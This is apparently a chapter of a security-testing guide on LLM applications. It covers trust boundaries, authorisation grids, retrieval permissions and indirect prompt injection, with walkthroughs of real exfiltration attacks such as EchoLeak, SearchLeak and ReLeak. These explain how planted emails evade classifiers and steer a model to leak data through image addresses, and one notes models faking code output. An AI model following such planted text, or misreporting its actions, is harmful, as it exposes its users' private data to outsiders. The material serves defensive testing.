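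The third method, "models as threat actors", turns Brauchler's earlier principle into a procedure. The tester replaces each model in the diagram with an attacker and asks what the attacker could now read or change that they couldn't before. Because this doesn't depend on a list of sources, it can reveal harms missing from the matrix because the tester overlooked a source. It also covers mistakes that models make without any attacker. The drawback is false alarms, since some models never read anything hostile. Brauchler also suggests replacing only the models that receive untrusted data, which is more precise but loses most of the method's advantages.

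GTKlondike's method is similar to this one in that it also treats the model's output as hostile. It is weaker at finding long routes, such as an email that leads to a payment three steps later, because the tester examines one boundary at a time. But STRIDE covers problems that a source/sink matrix doesn't, such as a payment that nobody can trace to the person who caused it. A tester with enough time has good reason to use both.

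### An invented example: a shop's support assistant

In this invented example, a shop has an AI assistant for the employees who answer customers' emails. An employee opens an email on the support screen and asks the assistant to handle it. The application sends the model a system prompt, the employee's request and the email. The model can call three tools, which look up an order, search the shop's help pages and issue a refund. It then writes an answer, usually with a draft reply to the customer. The support screen displays the answer as Markdown in the employee's browser, and the employee can edit the draft and send it. The conversation stays in the model's input until the employee closes the case.

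Employees may refund up to £100 per order, and anything larger needs a manager's approval, a rule the shop has put in the system prompt. A refund takes effect as soon as the model calls the tool, and the money goes back to the card that paid for the order. A dishonest customer could therefore buy something, keep it and try to get the money back. OpenAI describes a similar problem with human support staff, whose employer expects customers to mislead them sometimes and so uses deterministic systems to limit the refunds they can give.

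The tester marks who can write to each source. Anyone with an email address can write to the support inbox. Each order record contains a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, even though the record looks like the shop's own data. Any employee can edit the help pages, including warehouse staff who have no access to orders or refunds.

The tools run under service accounts. The account for looking up orders can read every order, the account for refunds can refund any order in full, and the account for searching help pages can read only those pages. The employee's browser will load images from any address.

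Before the application adds the email, the model's input comes only from the developer and the employee, so the tester can trust its output as much as the employee. Once the email is added, the tester should trust the output no more than anyone with an email address. The sender's address may be forged, so the tester can't assume that the customer sent the email. Under NCC Group's rule, the model should no longer look up orders or issue refunds, but the shop built it to do both. The tester can't resolve that conflict, but now knows that both tools need a check outside the model.

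The matrix for the assistant looks like this, with the possible writers in brackets:

| Sink | Customer email (anyone) | Delivery note (any customer) | Help page (any employee) | Employee's request (support staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Undeserved refund | Undeserved refund | Refund caused by someone outside the support team | Refund above £100 without a manager |
| Order lookup | Other customers' data enters the conversation | Other customers' data enters the conversation | Customers' data enters the conversation without need | None, as support staff may read all orders |
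| Markdown answer | Conversation leaks to the sender | Conversation leaks to the customer | Conversation leaks to someone outside the support team | None, as the employee can already read it |
| Draft reply | Sender receives other customers' data or a false promise | Customer receives other customers' data or a false promise | Many customers receive false advice | None, as the employee writes replies anyway |
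| Conversation history | Planted instructions affect later requests | Planted instructions affect later requests | Planted instructions affect later requests | None |

The help-page search has no row because every employee may read every page, and the search terms never leave the shop.

Testers use trust-flow tracking to connect the cells. For example, an email can make the model look up another customer's order, which brings that customer's name and address into the conversation. The model's Markdown answer can then include both in an image URL, which sends them to the email sender's server as soon as the answer is displayed, before the employee can read it.

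Imagining an attacker in the model's place also shows that the shop has set no limit on total refunds. Even if the payment service enforced the £100 limit, an attacker with direct use of the refund tool could issue hundreds of smaller refunds.

The tester now has to decide what to try first. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact alone, because multiplying impact by likelihood can make a severe but rare failure look acceptable. It points out that in a system with enough users, even one-in-a-million events happen regularly. A single shop has far fewer users, but an attacker who can keep sending emails also makes rare failures more likely. The ranking below puts leaks of customer data first, because the shop can't undo them, and then losses of money, from largest to smallest. Where the possible losses are similar, a case ranks higher if more people could attempt it.

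| Rank | What the tester tries | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email makes the assistant look up an order and put the customer's details in an image address | The employee's browser requests the image from the tester's server |
| 2 | An email makes the assistant look up another customer's order and copy it into the draft reply | The order system returns a record unrelated to the case |
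| 3 | An email makes the assistant issue many refunds of less than £100 | The payment service accepts them all |
| 4 | An email makes the assistant refund more than £100 | The payment service pays without a manager's approval |
| 5 | An email plants an instruction in the assistant's first answer, which causes a refund at the employee's next request | The payment service pays a refund that the employee didn't ask for |
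| 6 | A delivery note causes a refund when the assistant looks up the order | The payment service pays a refund that the employee didn't ask for |
| 7 | A warehouse employee edits a help page so that the assistant issues a refund | The payment service pays a refund that nobody on the support team asked for |
| 8 | A support employee asks the assistant for a refund above £100 | The payment service pays without a manager's approval |

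Every failure in the table is a fault in the software around the model. If the model refuses to follow the planted text, the tester can still test the refund tool by calling it directly or put the same image on the support screen.

Cases 7 and 8 come last partly because the shop knows who its employees are and can hold them responsible, but that depends on its records showing who wrote each instruction. In case 7, the refund log might list the support employee who opened the case, although a warehouse colleague wrote the instruction. STRIDE lists this kind of problem as repudiation, so for every refund that succeeds, the tester should also check whether the shop could trace it to the text that caused it.

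## How do testers check what the model is allowed to reach?

The map of the shop's support assistant shows a £100 limit on refunds in the system prompt, but not whether any code also enforces it. A tester can find out by writing the tool call for a £150 refund by hand, without having to persuade the model to make it.

### The direct tool-call test

In a direct tool-call test, the tester takes the model's place and sends a call to the gateway, the ordinary code that receives the model's calls and passes them to the services behind it. For example, the tester copies a real refund call from the application's logs, changes the amount to £150, which is over the refund limit, and sends it with the credentials the application would attach to a call from the model. If the payment goes through, the limit exists only in the prompt. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends this test for applications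 whose models call tools.

The tester should first send a call that ought to work, such as a £20 refund on an order in the open case. If that fails too, the £150 refund may have been refused only because the login had expired or the call contained a typo.

AppSec Labs' *Tool Use, Function Calling and Agency*, a testing firm's catalogue of test cases, tells testers to find out whether the check is in the prompt, in the code that routes the calls, or in the service that carries them out. For the shop, the tester sends the £150 refund request once to the gateway with a support employee's login, and once straight to the payment service with the assistant's service account. If the gateway refuses the refund and the payment service pays it, the shop has a real control, but any other program that uses the same service account can bypass it. This is worth reporting, though less urgent than a gateway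 that lets the refund through.

AppSec Labs asks its clients for accounts with different privileges, a list of the model's tools, and a way to see the calls the model makes. It also asks for a test copy of the system, because a successful test on the live one could issue a real refund.

The test measures what would happen if the model wrote such a call, not how often it would write one, so it can't settle a developer's objection that the model never would. But some attackers can send the call without using the model. Wysopal's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* describes CoreBreak, a set of attacks that Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented at the Black Hat conference in 2026. Software for running agents, from companies including Amazon and Google, accepted data formatted like a model's tool call without establishing where it came from, so some of the attacks worked without the model running.

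Similar behaviour remains in Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents. If the saved conversation ends with a tool call, the Python version of Strands can run the tool the next time the agent starts, without first querying the model. Amazon advises keeping the conversation history where users can't alter it, or removing such calls. A dependency scanner won't flag the problem, because no version is listed as vulnerable. A tester can check for it by submitting a conversation that ends in a forged tool call.

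### What the tester tries to break

Many applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which separate servers run the tools and hold the credentials for the systems behind them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that this can defeat access control, because the system behind an MCP server receives only the server's identity and can't tell one user from another. Some servers never check who is calling. Others ask for authorisation once and reuse it for everyone, and only a minority tie it to the caller. Nearly half of the 6,137 servers the researchers examined handled authorisation insecurely.

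To detect reused approvals, the tester has one user approve access to a tool and then calls the tool as a second user who has approved nothing. The tester also presents a valid access token that another service issued. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's specification, requires servers to check that each token was issued specifically for them. It also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a caller's token to another service without that check.

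When all requests share one account, only the checks in front of that account limit what each caller can reach. GitLab's *Grackle* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes an MCP server that used one key with full access for every request to a backend that didn't check callers. Each tool had to do its own checking, and several tools that changed data lacked a check that similar tools had. An agent limited to one task could therefore alter another task. Testers who tried one tool and assumed the rest behaved the same way would miss this.

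Some tools have a user ID field that the model fills in. The tester logs in as one user and enters another user's ID. AppSec Labs recommends testing file paths, fragments of database queries and extra fields that the normal interface never sends in the same way. In the shop, the tester might add a field to the £150 refund that names a manager as having approved it. A service may accept such a field because it came from the application and not directly from a user.

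Even when the user's ID is right, the requested record may belong to someone else. *AuthProbe* (2026) gives OWASP's definition of broken object-level authorisation: a service acts on a record identifier from the caller without verifying that the caller is entitled to that record. To test for this fault, testers usually take two accounts that each own some records, log in to one, and request the other's records by identifier.

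Testers need to check permissions for reading, changing and deleting separately, as *Otto Support* (2026), by the security firm Bishop Fox, shows. The firm built a deliberately vulnerable support-ticket system and called its tools directly, without a model. An ordinary user could not read or edit other people's tickets. But the delete tool didn't check who owned a ticket, and the user deleted ticket 4201, someone else's billing dispute.

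Tools that query a database need finer checks. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three questions: whether the user may access the person or thing in the query, whether the user's role covers that area of the business, and which fields the application should hide. A support employee might be entitled to see a customer's address but not their payment details. The application also has to check access before it offers the user a choice of matching records. If an employee asks about "Khan's order" and the application replies with a list of customers called Khan, it has already disclosed their names.

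To test administrator functions, the tester compares the tools a low-privilege user can see with the full list, then calls the missing ones by name. Another post in Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* series recommends showing each user only the tools for their role, but says privileged tools also need role checks in their own code. Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* describes a real gateway that lacked an effective second check. An administrator could, for example, restrict a server connected to a personnel system to two HR employees, and Obot's interface hid the server from everyone else. But any logged-in user who had the server's ID could call the gateway directly and run the server's tools, limited only by what the credentials stored in Obot could reach.

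Another tool may give an attacker the ID needed to exploit such findings, although owners sometimes dismiss them because the attacker would have to know it. In Bishop Fox's test, a status tool that looked harmless returned the range of ticket IDs, 4201 to 4205. It also returned the payment service's internal network address. A tester would try that address in any tool that fetches web pages, because the application may be able to reach systems that are closed to outsiders. Testers can list every identifier, address and token that any tool returns and try each as input to the other tools. On longer chains, AppSec Labs also checks whether the user's identity and rights carry through every step or the application establishes them only at the start.

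### A test grid for the support assistant

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends writing access rules as a matrix of roles and features, with data as an optional third dimension. For the shop's assistant, the features are its tools and the data dimension is who owns each record. If the shop rents the software from a supplier that serves other shops on the same system, each shop is a tenant, and its data has to stay separate from the others'.

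The grid below lists small and large refunds as separate actions because different people may issue them. Each cell gives the correct response to a direct call.

| Action | Whose record | Not logged in | Warehouse employee | Support employee | Support manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Customer in the open case | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Look up order | Another customer of the shop | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
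| Look up order | Another shop's customer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund up to £100 | Customer in the open case | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Refund up to £100 | Another customer of the shop | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund up to £100 | Another shop's customer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund above £100 | Customer in the open case | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
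| Refund above £100 | Another customer of the shop | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund above £100 | Another shop's customer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Search help pages | This shop | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Search help pages | Another shop | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The three order actions, three owners and four roles make 36 cells. Help pages belong to a shop rather than a customer, so they add only 8 cells (1 × 2 × 4). The call should be allowed in 7 of the 44 cells and refused in the other 37.

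The assistant should refuse some access that the shop allows its staff. Support employees may read any order on the ordinary order screen, but the assistant should refuse to look up orders outside the open case, because the order system can't determine whether the employee or a customer's email prompted the call. The assistant should also refuse to show the help pages to warehouse employees, who may read them elsewhere, because the shop didn't build it for them.

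A short program can log in as each role, send the calls and compare the responses with the grid. In OWASP's example, the program reports that an ordinary user tried to delete a message and got a success code instead of the expected refusal code. The shop's tester should also check the payment service's records, because a tool could return an error after the money has been sent. If employees and managers get identical results for large refunds, the application probably uses one service account for everyone.

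OWASP advises running the tests at every release, since most authorisation faults appear when developers add or change features without working out the effect on access. Testers should record any cell they couldn't run as untested, because OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings.

Each cell in the grid tests only one call, so the tester needs separate tests for a hundred refunds of £90 and for amounts around the limit, such as £100 and £100.01. The grid also doesn't show whether the employee wanted an allowed call. A customer's email may have steered the model into making it.

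### Searching the index as different users

An order lookup names a record, so the order system can check who may see it. A document search names only a topic. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search systems rank documents by relevance and not by authorisation. When user u asks question q, a safe search returns only the documents d that meet both of these conditions:

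relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the relevance cut-off and P is the access policy. If the search checks only relevance, it will return a confidential document to anyone whose question matches it well.

The databases behind many of these searches store passages as vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. The vectors themselves are sensitive, because software can reconstruct most of a passage from its vector. OWASP therefore recommends giving a tester direct read access to the database, as if from a stolen backup, to try to recover the text from the vectors.

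The main retrieval test leaves out the model, as the direct tool-call test does. Suppose the shop adds managers' notes on suspected refund fraud to the index of help pages. A manager writes a note containing an unusual phrase, restricts it to managers, and waits for the application to index it in the normal way. The tester searches the index for the phrase as the manager, who should find it, then repeats the search as a support employee and as a user from another shop, neither of whom should find it.

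The tester also needs to ask ordinary questions, such as "Which customers ask for too many refunds?", because a search by meaning can return a note that shares few words with the question. For each passage returned, the tester checks whether the user they are querying as could open the original in the source system. If the index accepts only one service account, the tester can't query it as different users and has to test the code that calls it instead.

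Arceo and Narsing ran a test of this kind with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. In each configuration, they sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant looked for another tenant's documents. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, while none did with the check. They also tried 90 prompt injections, such as false claims to a privileged role. Without the check, these retrieved other tenants' data in 62% to 80% of attempts. None succeeded with the check, because it doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

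The high rates are unsurprising, since the queries targeted documents that nothing in the search blocked. They suggest that a tester who knows what to look for will find a missing check quickly, but they don't measure how many companies have left out the check.

Saved memories need the same test as documents. In an experiment in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), searching an agent's memory without access limits put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 model inputs. Checking permissions before ranking the memories kept all forbidden items out, and the search still found the items that users were entitled to see.

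Findings differ on whether applications leak text when they search first and remove forbidden passages afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, cites a result in which this approach still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, whereas checks inside the database eliminated leaks between tenants. But when the memory experiment filtered after the search, no forbidden item reached the model. Arceo and Narsing also found no leaks with later filtering, although it made the search results worse. When the index grew from 100 passages to 50,000, the share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 100% to 0.2%, because other tenants' documents crowded out the permitted ones.

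The disagreement may come from different definitions of exposure, since a forbidden passage can leave the database without reaching the model. The safest approach is therefore to record both what the search returned and what the application put into the model's input.

### A passage the model declines to use

Suppose a support employee asks a question, the fraud notes reach the model, and the model replies that it can't discuss them. OWASP counts this as a failure even though the employee learned nothing confidential, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

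Because Arceo and Narsing treat the model as an untrusted user, they assume it may leak any text it receives and require the check to happen before the application assembles the input. The refusal also protects only that one answer. The notes may stay in the conversation, where a differently worded question could reveal them, and the application may have copied them into its logs or sent them to the outside company that runs the model.

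If ordinary code instead discards the notes before the model receives them, the application has a deterministic control. The tester should try to get around it, for example by calling the search from another part of the application.

### How permissions go wrong in the index

When a forbidden passage appears, the tester has to find out why. NVIDIA's red team commonly sees three causes, and each needs a different test.

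The source system may have the wrong permissions, which the index then copies. If a manager accidentally shared the fraud notes with all staff, a support employee can open them in both places, and a test that compares the index with the source would pass. To catch this, the tester has to ask the owners of a sample of sensitive documents who is supposed to read them. An AI assistant makes old sharing mistakes more serious because employees can now come across a document without knowing it exists.

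Another cause is an over-privileged token for reading the source, combined with an index that drops the source's access restrictions. To look for this, the tester can compare what the token can open with what the assistant's least privileged user can open, then check the access labels on the passages that only the token should reach.

The permissions may also be right at first and go out of date. To test for this, the tester removes a user's access to a document in the source, repeats the search until the passage disappears, and records how long that took. An hour's delay may be fine for a returns policy, but not for a file that someone has just shared by mistake.

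Deleted documents need a similar test. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) found that Microsoft's Copilot still displayed information from a deleted document because the retrieval system had kept a cached copy.

The same delay can leak a confidential file that was shared by accident. Even if the owner withdraws the file before anyone opens it, the assistant may have indexed it in the meantime. OWASP advises checking that deleting, correcting or restricting a document takes effect in the index and in every cache.

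A cache can also give one user's results to another. The tester asks a question as a manager, so that the application saves the result, and then asks exactly the same question as a support employee. If the cache looks up results only by the question's wording, the employee may receive the manager's passages even though the index would not have returned them to the employee.

All of these checks depend on labels that record each passage's owner, tenant and permitted readers. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that nobody can change the ownership labels after the application adds a document. A tester should try to break that assumption by uploading a page that names another shop as its owner, editing the label on an existing page, and adding a page with no label, which the search should withhold from everyone. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences remain vulnerable when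 only 5% to 10% of labels are randomly wrong, so testers should consider accidental errors as well as forgery. OWASP also suggests forging a document's author, date or source to see whether the application then treats the text as more trustworthy. Documents that carry instructions for the model need a different test, which follows the planted text through to an action.

### Who can use the agent, and which secrets it holds

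Per-user checks are of little use if the application doesn't know who the user is. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) describes common mistakes in agents that employees build for themselves with little programming. In its example, someone on a support team connects a help desk agent to a database of customer information and turns off the login because they expect only colleagues to use it. If people outside the company can reach the agent, anyone with the link can question it.

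The tester tries to open the agent's address without logging in, then as an employee outside the intended group, and finally with the disabled account of someone who has left. The tester repeats this on the tool servers, because they may accept calls even when the agent's page requires a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that about 41% of 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication. The tester also checks old agents, because Microsoft warns that a published agent still answers calls after people stop using it and may keep running after its owner has left the company.

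Requiring users to log in doesn't help much if the agent then gives them all the permissions of the person who built it, a setup Microsoft calls author authentication. To detect it, the tester logs in as an ordinary employee and asks the agent for a record that the builder can open but the employee can't.

Finally, the tester looks for passwords, access keys and tokens. Builders sometimes paste these into an agent's settings while trying to make a connection work, and leave them there. The tester opens the settings with the least privileged account that can view them. The tester also searches tool results, error messages, logs and the full text that the application sends to the model. A working key in the model's input is a failure even if the model never repeats it, for the same reason that a forbidden passage is.

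With the owner's permission, the tester then tries each key to see what it gives access to, since a key for a public weather service matters much less than one for the payment system. Microsoft notes that a company's normal routine for replacing keys misses those pasted into an agent, so after the shop issues a new key, the tester should try the old one to confirm that it no longer works.

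## How do testers simulate an attack from planted text to damage?

The tester plants text where an attacker could, uses the application as an ordinary user would, and checks whether the planted text caused damage. This tests whether an outsider could get the model to write a harmful tool call, which a direct tool-call test can't show because it starts with the call already written.

### Four stages

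An indirect attack has to get through four stages. The attacker's text enters a source, such as the shop's support inbox. The application retrieves the text and adds it to the model's input. The text steers the model into writing something its user didn't ask for. That output then has an effect at a sink, such as a payment or a request to an outside server.

The tester saves evidence from every stage of the attack: the message in the inbox, the full text sent to the model, the model's raw output and the payment service's log. This evidence helps show why an attack failed. A spam filter may have deleted the email, the search may have ranked it too low, the model may have ignored it, or the payment service may have refused the refund. An owner who hears only that the attack failed could credit the payment service when the email never arrived.

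When one stage stops the attack, the tester can skip it. If the search doesn't return a planted document, the tester can put the passage into the model's input by hand. If the model ignores the passage, the tester can write the harmful output and pass it to the sink. The tester needs to label these results clearly, because a chain that worked only with the tester's help is a weaker finding than one that ran from start to finish. But the faults found this way are real, and a new model or a change to the search could expose them.

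### Planting text by the real route

Pasting a malicious email into the chat box tests a different attack from one that reaches the model through a tool, because models are trained to give a user's requests more weight than text from a tool. Pasting is the quickest method, but it also skips the steps an email normally goes through, such as scanning for attacks, conversion to plain text, and splitting into passages for the search index.

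A test that skips those steps can make the application look safer or weaker than it is, because the steps can hinder or help an attacker. A delivery-note field might cut off everything after 200 characters, which would remove most of a long instruction. A program that converts emails to plain text might keep white text on a white background, so the model would read a sentence that the employee can't see.

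For the shop, the tester sends the email from an outside account and lets the application process it normally. A colleague then logs in as an employee and asks the kind of question employees ask. The colleague shouldn't reuse words from the planted text, since a question that shares a document's wording is much more likely to retrieve it.

### Confirming what happened at the sink

Testers use harmless markers in place of real damage. A marker is usually a random string that the tester has just made up, so it can't appear anywhere by chance.

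Running code written by a model is one of the most serious problems that NVIDIA's red team keeps finding. Developers may want the model to draw a chart or do some arithmetic, so they pass its output to a function that runs any text as code. Such functions can also be deep inside a library that the developer didn't write, so the tester searches the libraries too. To confirm the flaw, the tester steers the model into writing code that creates an empty file with a random name, then checks that the file exists. The tester can't rely on the model's report that the code ran, because a model can generate convincing fake output for code that never ran. The tester also records which machine and account the code ran under, because code confined to an isolated environment with no data is a much smaller problem than code that can read the application's passwords.

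Planted text may take effect long after the conversation. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied programming tools with built-in AI agents. A developer asks the agent to set up a project, and the agent follows instructions that it finds online. An attacker who wrote those instructions can get the agent to add a command to a configuration file, which is routinely edited during setup. The command then runs every time the developer builds the project. Liu and colleagues got their text into configuration files in all nine combinations of agent and programming tool that they tried, and could run any command with every agent except Cursor's. A tester who stopped watching when the agent finished its task would have seen only a routine edit.

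Testers need a different check for databases. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) found that web applications built with LangChain, a library that connects models to other software, were highly susceptible to attacks in which a user's message leads the model to write a harmful database command. A successor, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), treats this as one case of a general pattern in which a model delivers an old kind of web attack to its target. It describes a chatbot whose database login lets it open every table and run any command. LangChain extracts the query from the model's reply and runs it, so an outsider with no direct access to the database can control it through the chatbot. The outsider doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates plain English into it.

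The parameterised queries that OWASP recommends work when the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. They offer little protection when the model writes the whole command, because the attacker then controls the command. To test for unauthorised reads, the tester puts a marker in a table that the user has no right to read and tries to get the chatbot to return the marker. To test for unauthorised changes, the tester creates a spare table and tries to get the model to alter it. In both cases the database log records which command ran.

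If an application inserts the model's answer into a web page without neutralising special characters, the reader's browser may run part of the answer as a script with the reader's login. In an application that is supposed to show plain text, a tester can start by getting the model to write a word in HTML bold tags. If the word appears in bold, the browser is interpreting the answer as HTML, and the tester moves on to a script that only changes the page's title. The tester also opens the page as a second user, because a saved answer could affect everyone who reads it. OWASP gives a similar example in which an attacker gets a script into a marketing email template written by the model, so the tester should also open the finished email in the programs its recipients use.

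### How an image carries data out

Johann Rehberger described data theft through Markdown images in mid-2023, according to NVIDIA, whose red team still finds applications that allow it. In the shop's support assistant, the attack would go like this:

1. The tester emails the shop, with instructions to look up an order and put the customer's name in the address of an image on the tester's server.
2. An employee asks the assistant about the email, and the application adds the email to the model's input.
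3. The model calls the order lookup, which returns the record of an invented customer.
4. The model writes an answer that includes the image. The image's address names the tester's server, followed by the customer's name.
5. The support screen converts the Markdown into a web page containing the image.
6. The employee's browser requests the image. It has to send the address to do so, and the name is part of the address.
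7. The tester's server records the request and returns a transparent image, so the employee sees nothing odd.

To tell whether the attack worked, the tester checks requests to their server for the invented customer's name, which was only in the order record. A visit alone isn't proof. Many companies' mail scanners open the links in incoming messages, so a visit may arrive before anyone has asked the assistant anything.

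A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody usually has to click it. Its visible text can hide the destination, so even a careful reader may click.

The shop could block the attack at step 5 by removing outside images from answers. It could also block it at step 6 with a content security policy, which limits where the browser can load a page's images from. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats, had both protections, but researchers still stole data from it this way.

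### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's data from Copilot by sending one email. The attacker had no account with the company and couldn't talk to Copilot, which only employees could use. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own description of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) draws on that description to match each step with the control it defeated.

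The first boundary was between the outside world and the mailbox. Anyone can send an employee an email, but Microsoft ran a classifier to stop emails with hidden instructions from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as though they were for the recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI.

The email would then reach the model's input only if Copilot's search returned it. The researchers couldn't predict what the employee would ask, so they wrote a very long email that repeated the instructions under many headings, such as leave of absence and questions for the personnel department. They expected the search system to split the email into passages that would each match different questions, and Copilot did retrieve it for questions on various topics.

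Nothing in the model's input separated the outsider's email from the company's own data. The email contained instructions to take the most sensitive information in the input and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company directs the model's use of data from inside it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to open files, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

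The next boundary was between the model and the chat window. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the most common Markdown syntax for them. It missed links that had the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows. The researchers could use such a link in an attack that worked if the employee clicked it. The same notation works for images, which load without a click.

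The last boundary was between the employee's browser and the attacker's server. Copilot's content security policy allowed images only from a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers searched the list for a site that would fetch any address it was given. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar function in Microsoft Teams had no such condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which was on the list, and Teams then requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

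The email also included an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they still had to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft knew of no affected customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

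Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to steal data from an AI system in production. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It was new in a narrower sense than Reddy and Gujral's description suggests, because earlier attacks, as Ravia explains, needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious text or could steal only limited kinds of data. Willison's point is more useful for deciding what to test. An application is at risk if it combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, as Copilot did.

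The classifier misclassified an unusual email, and a better classifier might make fewer such errors. The content security policy correctly enforced its list of approved sites, but the list itself was wrong. A tester can find that kind of mistake without using the model, by trying to get each approved site to fetch a page from the tester's server.

### Two more leaks from Copilot

In June 2026, the security firm Varonis published another Copilot attack, which Microsoft rated critical. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search question, which Copilot treated as an instruction as soon as the page opened. The instruction was to find an email and put its subject line, which might contain a login code, in an image's address.

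Microsoft wrapped dangerous answers so that the browser would show their contents as plain text. But Copilot displayed an answer while the model was still writing it and added the wrapping only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing's image search, which was on the approved list, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

A tester who looked only at the finished answer would have seen harmless text and marked the protection as working. To catch this flaw, the tester has to record the browser's network requests from the moment the answer starts to appear.

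Taler points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the link that gave Copilot instructions, the attacker couldn't have put an image in the answer. Without the delay in the wrapping, the image would have been harmless text, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request. Fixing any one weakness would have stopped this attack but left the other two open to someone with a different way in. A report that lists each weakness separately gives the owner a reason to fix all three.

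Bing soon turned up again. In December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). They reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, which was after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was patched. Each attack started with an email that got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and each sent the data out by a different route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the details:

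| Route | How the data left | CVE number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put the data in an image address, which Bing fetched | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Generated file | Copilot put the data in a web address inside a file, and Microsoft's background software opened the address | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code | Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

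Bing was on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025. The image attacks in SearchLeak and ReLeak may have used different Bing functions, but anyone testing every site on that list would have had reason to try Bing a year earlier.

The other two routes don't involve the victim's browser, so a content security policy can't stop them. The file route worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and Punto Informatico reports that it could send data even after the chat had ended. The code route worked even though Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the environment where Copilot runs code blocked outgoing traffic. Testers should therefore try to make an outside connection themselves rather than rely on the documentation.

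ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, had the same property. An email with hidden instructions made the research agent find private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing it. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or employer, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. For attacks like these, the most reliable evidence is the log of the server that receives the data.

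Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the record supports at least part of the criticism. More than a year after EchoLeak, emails still got past the classifier, and Copilot's new abilities gave attackers more ways to extract stolen data.

### Searching for chains automatically

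Following one chain by hand can take days, and an application with many sources and sinks has many possible chains. The ReLeak team used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. They found three working attacks, although Microsoft had already repaired the product after EchoLeak. This suggests that automated search is worth the effort even for applications that experts have examined before.

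Researchers have also adapted older methods for finding flaws in ordinary software. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for taint-style flaws in MCP servers. In a taint-style flaw, text from an untrusted source reaches a dangerous function without an adequate check. An analysis program can trace such paths through a server's source code, but some of the paths it reports will be harmless, perhaps because a check elsewhere blocks them. It is therefore useful that *VIPER-MCP* exploits the flaws as well as detecting them.

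A fuzzer runs software on a huge number of altered inputs and watches for failures. A greybox fuzzer also observes part of what happens inside the program, and builds its next inputs from those that triggered new behavior. *VeriGrey* (2026) applies greybox testing to AI agents. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that arise when an agent uses several tools in one workflow. For example, one tool might save the text of a web page to a file, and another might run files from the same folder. Together they let a stranger's web page run commands, but a test of either tool alone could find nothing wrong.

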